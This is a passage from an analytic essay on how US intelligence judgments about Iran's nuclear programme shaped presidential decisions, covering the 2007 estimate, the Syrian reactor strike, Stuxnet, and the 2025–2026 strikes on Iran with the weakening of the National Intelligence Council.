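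But Congress had required an estimate in the defence authorisation law for 2007, so the administration could not go without one, though Treverton thinks it might have preferred to. Copies went to Congress on Saturday 1 December. The 2005 judgment that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons was already public, and Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, expected members to compare it with the new estimate and accuse the White House of withholding information. Bush decided that weekend to declassify the key judgments, and they were released on Monday.

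The officials involved have given different reasons for releasing the findings. Cheney told Politico two days later that "everything leaks". Bush wrote in his memoir that he disliked the idea of releasing them but wanted to "shape the news stories with the facts". Fingar, the NIC's chairman, also thought the United States owed other governments a correction when its assessment changed, because it had used its intelligence for years to persuade them to act against Iran. McConnell's deputy, Donald Kerr, gave the public a similar explanation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran's nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude*. These reasons are compatible, but fear of a leak best explains the haste.

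The decision to publish came so late that nobody could adapt the text for the public. McConnell returned it with only trivial changes because the agencies had already approved the wording. Hadley felt he could not rewrite it either, because Congress had the original and would have compared the two versions. He called the affair "a Greek tragedy" and said the key judgments would have looked very different if the drafters had written them for the public. McConnell later told his staff that key judgments must give the whole story in context, and that they should try not to have unclassified ones at all.

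Treverton's advice to assume that key judgments will become public, and to write them accordingly, seems more realistic. The drafters could have done this from the start. As early as August 2006, Micah Zenko urged the administration in the Washington Post to publish the main findings of an estimate on Iran. He recalls in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that people were already leaking selected parts of the intelligence.

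The White House also had more warning than its complaints suggest. Fingar says that some senior officials in the administration and Congress heard, weeks before the estimate was final, that the judgment on weaponization might change. Hadley says that the agencies settled it only a week before the release. Both accounts could be true, but there are signs that Bush knew something in advance. *NIE on Iran Signals a Presidency in Decline*, a commentary in The Nation, repeats a journalist's observation that in August 2007 Bush stopped asserting that Iran had a weapons programme and began accusing it of seeking the knowledge to make a weapon. According to a Newsweek report summarised by JTA, a Jewish news agency, he also told Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, about the estimate a week before its publication, which would have been slightly before the agency heads approved it.

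### The reaction

Fingar planned to tell reporters that Monday afternoon that the agencies were more confident than before that Iran had run a secret weapons programme and lied about it. The reporters wanted to know why the government had been wrong for two years and the president had exaggerated the threat. Hadley, who briefed them later that day, said the estimate was "good news" because it showed that pressure on Iran was working. Kissinger wrote of the "extraordinary spectacle" of a national security adviser having to defend the president's policy against his own government's intelligence.

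In Congress the estimate improved the agencies' reputation, at least among Democrats. John Rockefeller, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, praised "a new willingness to question assumptions internally" and an independence from political leaders that had been missing. Critics of the administration took the estimate as proof that the administration had exaggerated the threat from Iran as it had the threat from Iraq. Some Senate Republicans wanted an outside commission to re-examine the findings, though nobody seems to have proposed one for the more alarming judgment of 2005.

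Supporters of a harder line also blamed individuals. Michael Hayden, then the CIA director, recalls that Douglas Feith and two or three others complained to him about Fingar and Van Diepen. Feith was a former Pentagon official who had helped make the case for war in Iraq. John Bolton, the former ambassador to the United Nations, argued that the drafters had gone beyond their job if they meant to dissuade Bush from a more forceful policy, and had done it badly if they had not foreseen the effect of the estimate's first sentence. Treverton considers Bolton's criticism overheated but "not wrong" about the sentence, because he finds it hard to believe that nobody anticipated how Congress would read it.

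Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory". The Jerusalem Center considered it a mixed blessing for him, because he had spent years presenting Iran's nuclear capability as an accomplished fact and the Americans had now said it was years away. Israeli officials rejected the conclusions and worried that they might have to act alone. Bush tried to reassure them when he visited Jerusalem in January 2008. Standing beside Olmert, he said that Iran "was a threat, Iran is a threat, and Iran will be a threat" unless other countries stopped it from learning how to build a bomb, according to the White House (2008) transcript. Newsweek's source said that Bush "all but disowned" the estimate in private. Olmert afterwards told the magazine that he was "very happy".

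After the estimate, it was harder to keep the governments negotiating sanctions united. The UN Security Council had unanimously imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006 and unanimously widened them in March 2007, and a third round was under discussion when the estimate appeared. Bush wrote that the Europeans, Russians and Chinese then lost their momentum. Phillips thought that Britain and France were still firm but that Russia and China were now freer to weaken a resolution. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, wrote that specialists on nuclear proliferation were at first delighted that the estimate would force a less warlike policy, but then began to fear that it would give Iran a long reprieve.

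The estimate did not end international pressure on Iran, although some had feared it would. The Security Council passed a third round of sanctions on 3 March 2008, by 14 votes to none with Indonesia abstaining. The resolution added people and companies to the travel bans and asset freezes, and asked governments to keep watch on Iranian banks and inspect some cargo. These measures were modest, and the estimate may well have weakened and delayed them. But Russia and China had also resisted tougher sanctions before December 2007, and the negotiating governments had already agreed in September to put off a vote.

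### Bush's own account

In his memoir *Decision Points*, published in November 2010, Bush wrote that he had directed the Pentagon to study what a strike would require. Ynet's *Bush admits considered attack on Iran* quotes his explanation that a strike would be "to stop the bomb clock, at least temporarily". According to a review in the Iran Times, Bush had two clocks in mind. He wanted to slow the bomb clock, which measured Iran's progress towards a weapon, and speed up the other, which measured how soon Iranian reformers could change the regime. He called air strikes his last resort, and he rejected direct talks because he thought they would legitimise Ahmadinejad. He chose to join the Europeans in offering Iran incentives, with sanctions if it refused.

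Consortium News' *Iran-Nuke NIE Stopped Bush on War* quotes Bush as saying that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side". He asks how he could "possibly explain using the military to destroy the nuclear facilities" of a country that, according to his own agencies, had no active weapons programme. Bush knew that the estimate was more qualified than that, but the public had heard only its first clause, and he had already taken the country to war once over weapons that did not exist.

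Bush's own account is the best evidence that the estimate restrained him, since he would have given the order to strike. A group of former intelligence officers, writing in Common Dreams (2018), goes further and credits the estimate with having "helped prevent the launch of another unnecessary war the following year". But they were defending a high point of their former profession, and Bush also had reasons to stress that the estimate had constrained him. By the time his book came out, Iran was enriching uranium to 20 per cent, and he could point to the analysts as the reason he had not kept his promise to stop it.

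Bush complains in his memoir that the many reports of his war plans "missed the point", because he was trying to hold a coalition together in order to *avoid* a war. He does not say that he had been about to attack. If his account is true, the estimate mainly took away a threat that would have helped him press Iran to give up enrichment, even if he never intended to carry it out. The Saudis evidently suspected that he had wanted to be rid of the option of attacking. He recalls telling King Abdullah and other Saudi leaders that he was confident they all believed he had written the estimate himself to avoid taking action, and that he was as angry about it as they were.

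### How likely was an American strike?

The threat of an American strike was weaker than it looked even before the estimate. Robert Gates, who became defense secretary in December 2006, had told senators at his confirmation hearing that he would support attacking Iran only as an absolute last resort. Admiral William Fallon, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, publicly complained in the autumn of 2007 about constant talk of another war. More than 150,000 American troops were in Iraq at the time, within easy reach of Iranian rockets and Iranian-armed militias, and thousands more were fighting in Afghanistan. Any president would have hesitated to start a third war, and George W. Bush had little more than a year left in office and faced a Congress controlled by Democrats.

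Even Bolton, a committed hawk, thought that the advocates of force had already lost and did not expect an attack. When the Los Angeles Times asked him on the day of the release how the estimate would affect the debate inside the administration, he answered, "There really isn't any debate." He thought Gates and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had "fundamentally won", and that the estimate conveniently suited what the administration was already doing. This view is hard to reconcile with his other complaint, that the drafters might have been trying to talk Bush out of a tougher policy.

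Other evidence suggests that the estimate did make a strike less likely. Cheney favoured force and still had influence with the president, and some observers noticed an immediate change after the release. A speaker at a panel on the estimate agreed that the threat of force was now off the table, at least for a while (Brookings Institution, 2012, transcript). The Jerusalem Center made the same judgment two days after the release and expected very strong opposition to any order to attack. Gates's memoir also gives this view some support. Although he opposed a strike, he complained that no estimate in his career had done more harm to American interests and diplomacy, which suggests he thought it had a real effect.

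Both sides can be largely right, because the estimate could have greatly reduced the chance of an attack that was already unlikely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an American attack before Bush left office was 10 per cent without the estimate and 3 per cent with it. The estimate would then have cut the risk by more than two-thirds, even though there was a 90 per cent chance of no attack without it. Nobody can work out the real numbers from memoirs and interviews, but the evidence produced so far falls well short of showing that a strike was likely in 2008 and that the estimate stopped it.

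How the estimate restrained Bush is clearer than how much it restrained him. He rejected the finding in private, but he could not easily have justified an air campaign to Congress and the public, because his opponents would have quoted the estimate's first sentence against him. This restraint depended on the estimate being published, or at least on Congress having the text. If the analysts had given the same conclusion only to the White House, Bush would have had much less to explain.

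### The Syrian reactor

Bush had faced a similar choice a few months earlier, over a target that was far easier to destroy. In April 2007 Meir Dagan, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, brought Hayden photographs of what appeared to be a nearly finished nuclear reactor in the Syrian desert at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates. Hayden recalls in an interview in Ynet's *Ex-CIA director* that Bush ordered the CIA to be sure and insisted that nothing leak. The orders conflicted because being sure meant involving more people, which made a leak more likely.

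The CIA's specialists first checked the photographs for forgery. They suspected that someone had altered the writing on a truck in one photograph, but the others passed the check, and a computer model of the building based on them matched other images of the site. Hayden then formed a red team of analysts who had not worked on the case, gave them all the evidence and told them to argue that the building was not a reactor. Their best alternative was that it must be a fake reactor, which would have been a strange thing for Syria to build in secret.

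At the decisive meeting in June, Hayden gave Bush four judgments. Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), an article by the nuclear specialist Jeffrey Lewis, reproduces them from an account by the journalist Bob Woodward:

| Judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The building is a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea have cooperated on nuclear work for ten years | High |
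| North Korea built the reactor | Medium |
| The reactor is part of a nuclear weapons programme | Low |

The agencies had low confidence because of what they could not find. A reactor of this type produces plutonium inside its spent fuel, and a country that wants a bomb needs a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium and people to design the weapon. The CIA had found no sign of either, and no means of making the reactor's uranium fuel. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, officials later said that the low-confidence judgment rested on "the physical evidence".

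The Syrian reactor case shows how a confidence level can mislead even when analysts use it correctly. The agencies had no good alternative explanation for the reactor, and Rice later wrote in a classified cable that there was good reason to believe it "was not intended for peaceful purposes". Under the analytic standards, a weapons purpose was therefore likely, or very likely, though the evidence for it was thin. Someone who hears only "low confidence" may well conclude that Syria probably had no weapons programme, which is not what the analysts thought.

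Hayden seems to have understood this. Woodward reports that Hayden later told others he had shaped the presentation to discourage an attack because the intelligence was weak. Hayden's account to Ynet differs slightly. He recalls telling Bush that the reactor was part of a weapons effort and expressing low certainty only about the missing plants and scientists. In both accounts, he did more than report the intelligence. Few people who remember Iraq will object to a CIA director who leans towards caution, but one who favored an attack could also choose which doubt to put last.

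Only Cheney argued for bombing the Syrian reactor. Hayden remembers Bush concluding that "this is not imminent danger, and therefore, we will not do this". Bush gives a somewhat different reason in his memoir, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Bush*. He writes that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". He also recalls telling Olmert that he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies said that this was a weapons programme. He had considered a covert raid but thought it too risky to get a team in and out. He preferred to expose the reactor and demand, under threat of force, that Syria dismantle it.

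Lewis finds the reasoning baffling. If Syria was building a secret reactor that made no sense except for weapons, he sees no reason to have been reassured that the agencies hadn't found the reprocessing plant, since they might not have known where it was. And the time to bomb a reactor is before it starts, because a later attack may spread radioactive material. This objection is reasonable, but it counts more against the claim that the danger was slight than against the decision to try an ultimatum first. A reactor that has not started has produced no plutonium, so Syria still had time to back down, though perhaps only weeks or months.

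Olmert told Bush that his strategy was "very disturbing", and on 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed the building. American restraint did not stop Israel, for several reasons. The Israelis had discovered the reactor themselves and agreed with the Americans about what it was, but they required less proof of its purpose because a mistake would harm them more. Their air force could strike a single building above ground without help. Israel could also block the alternative, an ultimatum, because it would have required publishing Israeli photographs, which Dagan would not allow.

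The two governments disagreed most about how Syria would respond. CIA analysts expected President Bashar al-Assad to retaliate with war, because he could not risk another humiliation after his army's withdrawal from Lebanon. Dagan thought Assad would do nothing if Israel kept quiet, because retaliating would mean admitting to a secret reactor. Hayden concedes that Dagan was right. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018. American officials waited until April 2008 to publish their findings. In JTA's *Bush explains timing of Syria disclosures* (2008), Bush says he judged that the risk of retaliation had fallen by then, and adds that the disclosure was meant as a message to Iran.

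Afterwards the CIA team made a small commemorative coin with the words "No core/No war". Lewis reads this as two aims, to keep the reactor from starting and to avoid a wider conflict. The United States achieved both, but only because Israel bombed the reactor. Hayden says he was "pretty comfortable" that Israel would strike if the Americans did not. A president can more easily insist on high standards of proof when he expects an ally with lower ones to act, and it is hard to know whether Bush would have done so if Israel had been unable to reach the site.

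Five months before the Iran estimate reached him, Bush refused to bomb an isolated building in Syria that his agencies were sure was a reactor. He was therefore already unlikely to attack Iran's much larger and better-protected programme. But he refused partly because his agencies would not say with any confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, which makes it easier to believe him when he says that their verdict on Iran mattered.

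### Israel's requests in 2008

Natanz was a much harder target than the Syrian reactor. Its centrifuge halls are underground, and the shortest route from Israel crosses Iraq, where the United States then controlled the airspace. In 2008 Israel asked Washington for specialised bunker-busting bombs and for permission to fly over Iraq, as David Sanger of the New York Times reported the following January. The White House deflected both requests, according to a summary of his report in the Los Angeles Times' *Bush denied Israeli plea on Iran hit*.

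Olmert also raised the subject with Bush alone on 14 May 2008, during celebrations of Israel's sixtieth anniversary. Bush told him that he would not support an attack and did not expect to change his mind during the rest of his presidency. *Israel Asked US for Green Light to Bomb Nuclear Sites in Iran* (2008), a Guardian article carried by Common Dreams, attributes this account to European diplomats. Israeli planning evidently continued, because in June more than a hundred Israeli fighter jets flew an exercise over the Mediterranean, covering about the distance from Israel to Natanz.

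Israel did not attack Iran in 2008, and American restraint seems to have held it back this time because it needed American help. None of the reasons given for the refusal depended on the estimate. The diplomats cited the danger that Iran would retaliate against American forces and shipping, and doubts that Israel could destroy the programme in a single assault. Sanger's sources said that Gates and others had persuaded Bush that an open attack would probably fail, lead Iran to expel the inspectors and drive its work further out of sight. The estimate may have made Israel more inclined to act alone, by convincing its leaders that the Americans would not attack.

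### Sabotage at Natanz

Instead of the bombs, Bush offered Israel more information about a secret American effort to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme. The best-known part of that effort was the computer code that outsiders later named Stuxnet. Journalists, citing American and Israeli officials, have attributed Stuxnet to the two countries, but neither government has officially admitted to it.

Stuxnet entered the isolated network at Natanz, probably on a portable memory stick, and searched for the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges. An early version closed valves to build up gas pressure inside the machines. A later version changed the speed of the motors. Iran's centrifuges normally turned about a thousand times a second, and the code briefly raised this to about 1,400, then weeks later slowed them almost to a stop. It showed the operators normal readings so that they would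 blame bad parts or their own mistakes. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, and outside experts think Stuxnet was the likely cause. Iran's output of enriched uranium soon recovered, so the delay was probably modest.

Sanger reported in 2012 that the cyber operation against Iran had begun in 2006, and security researchers later traced an early version of the code to 2007 or before, so the estimate cannot have caused the operation. His report of January 2009 had dated a new covert programme to early 2008, just after the estimate, which fits the idea that the estimate closed off an open attack and so pushed Bush towards a secret one. At most, the estimate made an existing operation more valuable, both as the remaining way to slow Iran down and as a means of persuading Israel to hold off. Sanger's sources said that the Americans drew the Israelis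 deeply into the work partly to persuade them not to attack.

The estimate did nothing to discourage the sabotage. Its main finding did not cover the declared centrifuges at Natanz, which Stuxnet attacked, so an official who accepted the whole estimate could still have wanted to slow them down. Covert action also avoids the difficulty that Bush describes in his memoir, because the president does not have to explain it to the public. He must approve it in writing and report it to the congressional intelligence committees, or in extraordinary cases only to eight senior members of Congress. Most people learned about Stuxnet only because it spread to computers outside Natanz and a small security firm in Belarus found it in June 2010.

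## How the safeguards fared before the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

When President Donald Trump considered bombing Iran in June 2025, the intelligence agencies still believed that Iran had suspended its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 and had not restarted it. Bush said the same judgment had tied his hands in 2007. The reforms after Iraq were supposed to make it possible for analysts to give presidents this kind of unwelcome answer. They gave it to Trump, but he ordered the strikes anyway, and in February 2026 he went to war with Iran again.

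### The 2025 judgment and the June strikes

On 25 March 2025, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that US intelligence agencies still did not think Iran was building a bomb (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*, 2025). She also warned that a decades-old taboo in Iran on discussing nuclear weapons in public had weakened over the previous year, which had probably emboldened the officials who wanted them. This change and Iran's unprecedented stockpile of enriched uranium made the picture more worrying than it had been in 2007.

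After Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, reporters asked Trump about Gabbard's March testimony. He answered, "I don't care what she said." O'Neill (2025), in *Israel-Iran war exposes danger of Trump valuing loyalty over intelligence*, treats this remark as an instruction to Gabbard. She soon said publicly that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks" and that she and Trump were "on the same page", and she blamed the press for misrepresenting her testimony. O'Neill, a retired CIA executive who once edited the president's daily intelligence briefing, objects that she offered no new intelligence to support the change.

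Gabbard's two statements could both be true. In March she described what Iran's leaders had decided, and in June she described what Iran could do if they decided otherwise. But someone who heard only the June statement would have thought Iran was much closer to having a bomb. ICD 203 would have required an analyst who shifted the emphasis of a written assessment this far to explain why, but the directive does not cover a director's public remarks.

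On 22 June 2025, American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites, including Fordow. When interviewers pressed Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the intelligence behind the strikes, he said, "Forget about the intelligence." Vice President JD Vance said he trusted Trump's instincts as much as he trusted the intelligence agencies. Rubio's answer makes some sense, because a government that attacks over what Iran could build does not need evidence that Iran has started building it.

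### The case for attacking before there is proof

The IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the June strikes, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The now-defunct 2015 nuclear agreement had set a limit of 3.67 per cent. To enrich natural uranium to 90 per cent, a plant has to remove roughly 992 of every thousand atoms, and at 60 per cent only about four of those remain to be removed. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one weapon. Iran's stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of it, so Iran had done nearly all the enrichment for about ten bombs.

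CIA Director John Ratcliffe cited this stockpile in March 2026 when he defended the second war before the House Intelligence Committee. According to Jewish Insider's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard keeps some distance from controversial aides*, he gave little weight to an Iranian religious ruling against nuclear weapons while Iran was accumulating this material. He argued that uranium enriched to 60 per cent had no civilian purpose and that every other country that made it had gone on to seek weapons. He called it "weapons grade", a term that usually means about 90 per cent, but the slip hardly matters because so little further enrichment was needed to reach that level.

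Iran may also have built up the stockpile to stay close to a bomb without building one, or to have something to trade away in negotiations. The agencies had judged since 2007 that Iran was keeping its options open. An analyst using Heuer's method would therefore treat the stockpile as weak evidence of a decision to build a bomb, because it fits these other explanations about as well. Supporters of an attack can accept this and still argue that Iran's leaders could change their minds faster than anyone could find out.

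Someone who thinks an Iranian bomb would be a catastrophe can reasonably conclude that proof of weaponization would come too late. *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (JNS, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that before the strikes American agencies estimated that Iran could build a bomb within three to six months. A National Intelligence Estimate typically takes just as long to write. Weaponization work is also easy to hide, and the agencies had needed nearly four years to notice that Iran had halted it. If they took two months to detect a restart and Washington argued about it for another month, Iran might already have a bomb, or at least have moved its uranium beyond the reach of aircraft.

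But steps other than weaponization could also have given warning. IAEA inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily before the June attacks, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They would probably have noticed if Iran had removed its 60 per cent uranium or begun to enrich it further at a declared plant. Iran could have done the final enrichment at a secret plant, but only with uranium that the inspectors were counting. It could have expelled the inspectors first, but that would also have been a warning.

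If Iran's capability is enough to justify an attack, the intelligence agencies' judgment about its leaders' decisions becomes almost irrelevant. A president then most needs to know how far bombing would reduce that capability and for how long, which estimates traditionally leave out.

### How much time the strikes gained

Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Within days, a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency leaked. It put the setback at only a few months, and Trump called the intelligence "very inconclusive". The CIA soon said it had evidence of severe damage (Defense One, 2026).

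American agencies later estimated that Iran would need nine to twelve months to build a bomb, three sources told Reuters. The strikes had therefore delayed a possible bomb by roughly six months, which is much closer to the leaked assessment than to Trump's description. They had nevertheless destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The plants mattered less than they would have in 2007, because Iran had already done most of the work of enriching its stockpile. If Iran could dig the uranium out, it would need only a small plant to finish enriching it.

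In May 2026, the estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb was still nine to twelve months. Such estimates normally count from the day a government decides to build one, so they do not shrink just because time passes. They should shrink if the country rebuilds its plants, so the unchanged estimate suggests that Iran had recovered little of what it lost. But two months of a second war had not lengthened the estimate either. The administration was reportedly considering ground raids to seize uranium from tunnels at Isfahan, so officials evidently knew that uranium remained there after the bombing.

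### The decision of February 2026

In the weeks before the second war, the intelligence gave less support for an attack than it had in June 2025. The New York Times, as relayed by TRT World, reported that American and Israeli agencies had found little evidence that Iran had resumed high-level enrichment or taken concrete steps towards a warhead. They believed much of the uranium remained buried and out of reach. The United States was meanwhile moving an aircraft carrier, fighter jets and missile defences to the region. A White House spokeswoman replied that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon and that Trump meant what he said.

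The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, and the first strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The administration gave several reasons for the war. On 1 March the White House called it a campaign against an "imminent nuclear threat". Three days later Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks if he had not attacked, according to Time (2026). His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, wrote in a post that he had "strong and compelling evidence" that Iran would otherwise have struck first (Jacobson, 2026, *Gabbard says president, not intelligence community, determines imminent threats*).

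Leavitt's claim describes pre-emption and, if true, might have justified a war even without a nuclear danger. She said the evidence came from "many sources and factors" but did not describe any of it, so outsiders cannot judge it. Trump's claim is easier to check, because the agencies' estimate was nine to twelve months and, the day before he spoke, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was "no evidence of Iran building a nuclear bomb".

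Even without the two-week claim, a supporter of the war could still point to the stockpile. Iran was refusing to let inspectors into the bombed sites, so nobody was counting the uranium, and a dash for a bomb would have been harder to detect than a year earlier. But Iran now needed about twice as long to build one, and would first have had to dig up the material in view of American satellites. The capability argument was strong in June 2025, but by February 2026 Washington had considerably more time to look for proof.

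### Who judges whether a threat is imminent

Gabbard testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee again on 18 March 2026, eighteen days into the war. In her prepared remarks, published in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she wrote that the June strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort since then to rebuild it. She left out the part about rebuilding when she spoke. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner accused her of omitting "the parts that contradict the president", and that she answered that time had been running long.

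Senator Jon Ossoff then read the missing sentence back to her, and she confirmed that it was the agencies' assessment. He repeatedly asked whether the agencies had also assessed that Iran posed an imminent nuclear threat. According to the transcript from Ossoff's office, *Sen. Ossoff Presses Director of National Intelligence on Imminent Threat*, she said that Iran still intended to rebuild, but that only the president could determine what was imminent. ABC News reports that she told a congressman the next day that she stood by this. She declined to say whether Iran had been weeks away from a weapon.

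Gabbard was partly right, because only a president can decide how near a danger must be before he uses force. But how long Iran would need to build a bomb and whether its leaders had ordered one are intelligence questions, and the agencies had addressed both in 2007. Stephen Marrin, who directs a university programme in intelligence analysis, told Jacobson that judging how imminent a threat is was "absolutely" the agencies' responsibility. Gabbard could have given Ossoff the estimated time to a weapon and let Trump judge whether the threat was imminent. By leaving the whole question to Trump, she avoided telling Congress whether he had the facts right.

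Gabbard's account of Iran also changed overnight. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026), her statement to the House committee on 19 March, she said that before the war Iran had been "trying to recover" from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure and intended to rebuild. Ratcliffe told the same hearing that work to rebuild nuclear facilities and centrifuges had continued. Gabbard's two statements are compatible if "recover" meant something like clearing rubble and sealing tunnels, but Ratcliffe's is hard to reconcile with the assessment she had confirmed to Ossoff. The two committees therefore heard quite different accounts of whether Iran was rebuilding, and Gabbard did not explain the change in her House statement.

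One senior official, Joe Kent, resigned that week with a public letter saying that Iran had posed no imminent threat. Kent directed the National Counterterrorism Center, which is part of Gabbard's office. He also claimed that Israel and its American supporters had tricked the administration into the war, and many people condemned the letter as antisemitic. Trump and Ratcliffe distanced themselves from him, according to Newsday.

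Kent's view on the nuclear question was close to the agencies' written assessment. But his job was counterterrorism, and his accusations about Israel made the rest of the letter easy to dismiss. NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump* reports that he had also quarrelled with the FBI, which stopped sharing some intelligence with his centre for several weeks in late 2025. The Energy Department's objections about the aluminium tubes at least appeared in the estimate before Congress voted on the Iraq war, whereas Kent resigned more than two weeks after the bombing of Iran started, too late to inform the decision to attack.

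### Changes at the NIC, the CIA and the director's office

The institutions that produced the 2007 estimate were already weaker before each attack. In May 2025, a month before the first strikes, Gabbard removed the two senior CIA officers who were leading the NIC. O'Neill notes that they had just produced a judgment on Venezuela that contradicted the White House. In a June 2026 Reuters report carried by Japan Today, an intelligence official gave a different explanation, that the two had created a toxic workplace and had a history of politicizing intelligence, but provided no evidence.

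In August 2025 Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials, exposing an undercover CIA officer in the process. She accused them of politicizing and leaking intelligence but offered no proof. Critics saw the move partly as revenge for a 2017 assessment that Russia had tried to influence the 2016 election in Trump's favour.

Gabbard was also feuding with the CIA. In April 2025 she had set up the Director's Initiatives Group, a task force to root out alleged politicization. People at the CIA thought the group was evading the normal rules for sharing and declassifying intelligence, while Gabbard's officials complained that the CIA was withholding material from it. Gabbard had closed the group by February 2026, but her office and the CIA continued to work largely apart.

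In 2025 the CIA stopped co-writing the National Intelligence Council's assessments, of which it had been the main author, according to Banco and Landay (2026) in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*. The council also lost staff and worked more slowly. Five current and former officials told Banco and Landay that none of its assessments had focused on the war in Iran.

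Trump still received the CIA's own analysis in his daily briefing, but he and Congress lost the joint review in which other agencies can record their doubts, as the Energy Department did in 2002 and 2007. Someone who reads only a CIA paper may never learn that another agency disagrees.

Both organisations dispute this account. The CIA's spokeswoman said it "participates fully" in providing assessments through the NIC, and an official in the director's office said the number of assessments was close to "historic trendlines". Reuters itself reported that the CIA still shared intelligence with the council and worked with it on some reports. Most of the people who described the breakdown were anonymous and several had left the government, so some may have had grievances. But another official, while praising Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton, conceded that Gabbard "did not utilize the NIC", which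 undercuts the denials.

Gabbard's office also briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to members of Congress and their staffs after the June 2025 strikes, and again after American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking. Both pauses came when members had the most reason to ask what the intelligence had been.

Two former officials and one current one told Banco and Landay that some analysts now avoid writing anything that contradicts the White House, for fear of retaliation. The officials did not say which subjects the analysts avoid. Analysts' judgments on Iran's nuclear work contradicted the president in both years, so they had clearly not been silenced on that subject, but outsiders cannot tell which other assessments they decided not to write. Gabbard resigned in June 2026 and Clayton took over in August. Relations have since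 improved, and Clayton has resumed briefing Congress on threats to elections, but in November officials said that problems from the feud persisted.

### Compared with 2007

| Safeguard | 2007 | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' judgment | Iran had halted its weapons programme | Iran had not restarted it | Little sign of renewed enrichment or warhead work |
| Joint assessment | A year of work by all the agencies | NIC's leaders removed the month before | CIA no longer co-writing NIC assessments |
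| Congress | Required the estimate and received it | Heard the judgment in March; reports stopped briefly after the strikes | Received the written judgment 18 days into the war |
| Public | Key judgments released | Testimony public for three months | Press reports before the war, official text after it began |
| Inspection | At declared sites, under weaker rules than before 2006 | Almost daily until the attack | None at the bombed sites |

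The most important safeguard in 2007 was that Bush expected to have to explain himself. Trump faced much the same published judgment in June 2025 and said that he did not care. No law required him to accept the judgment or explain why he disagreed. Publication allowed critics to cite it against him, but this could restrain him only if he cared about their criticism.

Stronger institutions might not have changed either decision. If the NIC had produced a full estimate in January 2026, it would presumably have contained the same judgment that Gabbard later submitted to the Senate. Trump also seems to have received warnings about a war's possible consequences. According to Jewish Insider, intelligence officials confirmed to the House committee that they had briefed him on possible disruption to energy markets and a possible turn to harder-line leadership in Iran.

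Some of the difference also has nothing to do with intelligence. In 2007 Iran had no uranium near bomb grade, and American troops in Iraq were exposed to Iranian retaliation. By March 2025, as Gabbard told senators, the fighting around Gaza had weakened Iran's defences and its allied militias. Israel had already started the war that June, so Trump was deciding whether to join it. An attack was therefore less risky than it had been for Bush, and the case for one was stronger. The decline of the NIC made it harder to test the administration's claims, but it was not the main cause of the strikes.

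### What outsiders can still find out

The attacks have left the intelligence agencies with less evidence for their next judgment. Iran has not let the IAEA into the bombed facilities since June 2025. Inspectors cannot locate the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent or another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Grossi wrote in November 2026 that he could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Reuters reports that his agency is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect.

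American intelligence fills part of the gap. Gabbard told the House committee in March 2026 that the agencies had "high confidence" that they knew where the enriched uranium was, but she did not claim that anyone had counted it. She also admitted that the agencies understood Iran's leaders less well than before the war, because so many were dead. Israeli strikes had badly injured Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, whom she considered more extreme than his father. She could not tell who was making decisions. The war made both Iran's capability and its intention harder to judge, and may also have changed that intention. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that Iran's case for building a weapon may be growing.

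The heaviest fighting ended in April, but strikes resumed over the summer, and the intelligence agencies continued to give the president unwelcome assessments. In July American analysts judged that military action was unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). In November the Wall Street Journal reported another assessment at odds with Trump's claims, which estimated that Iran retained 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran retains an estimated 1,500-2,500 missiles, WSJ reports*. The analysts had only low confidence in this assessment because they could not tell how many missiles were ready to launch.

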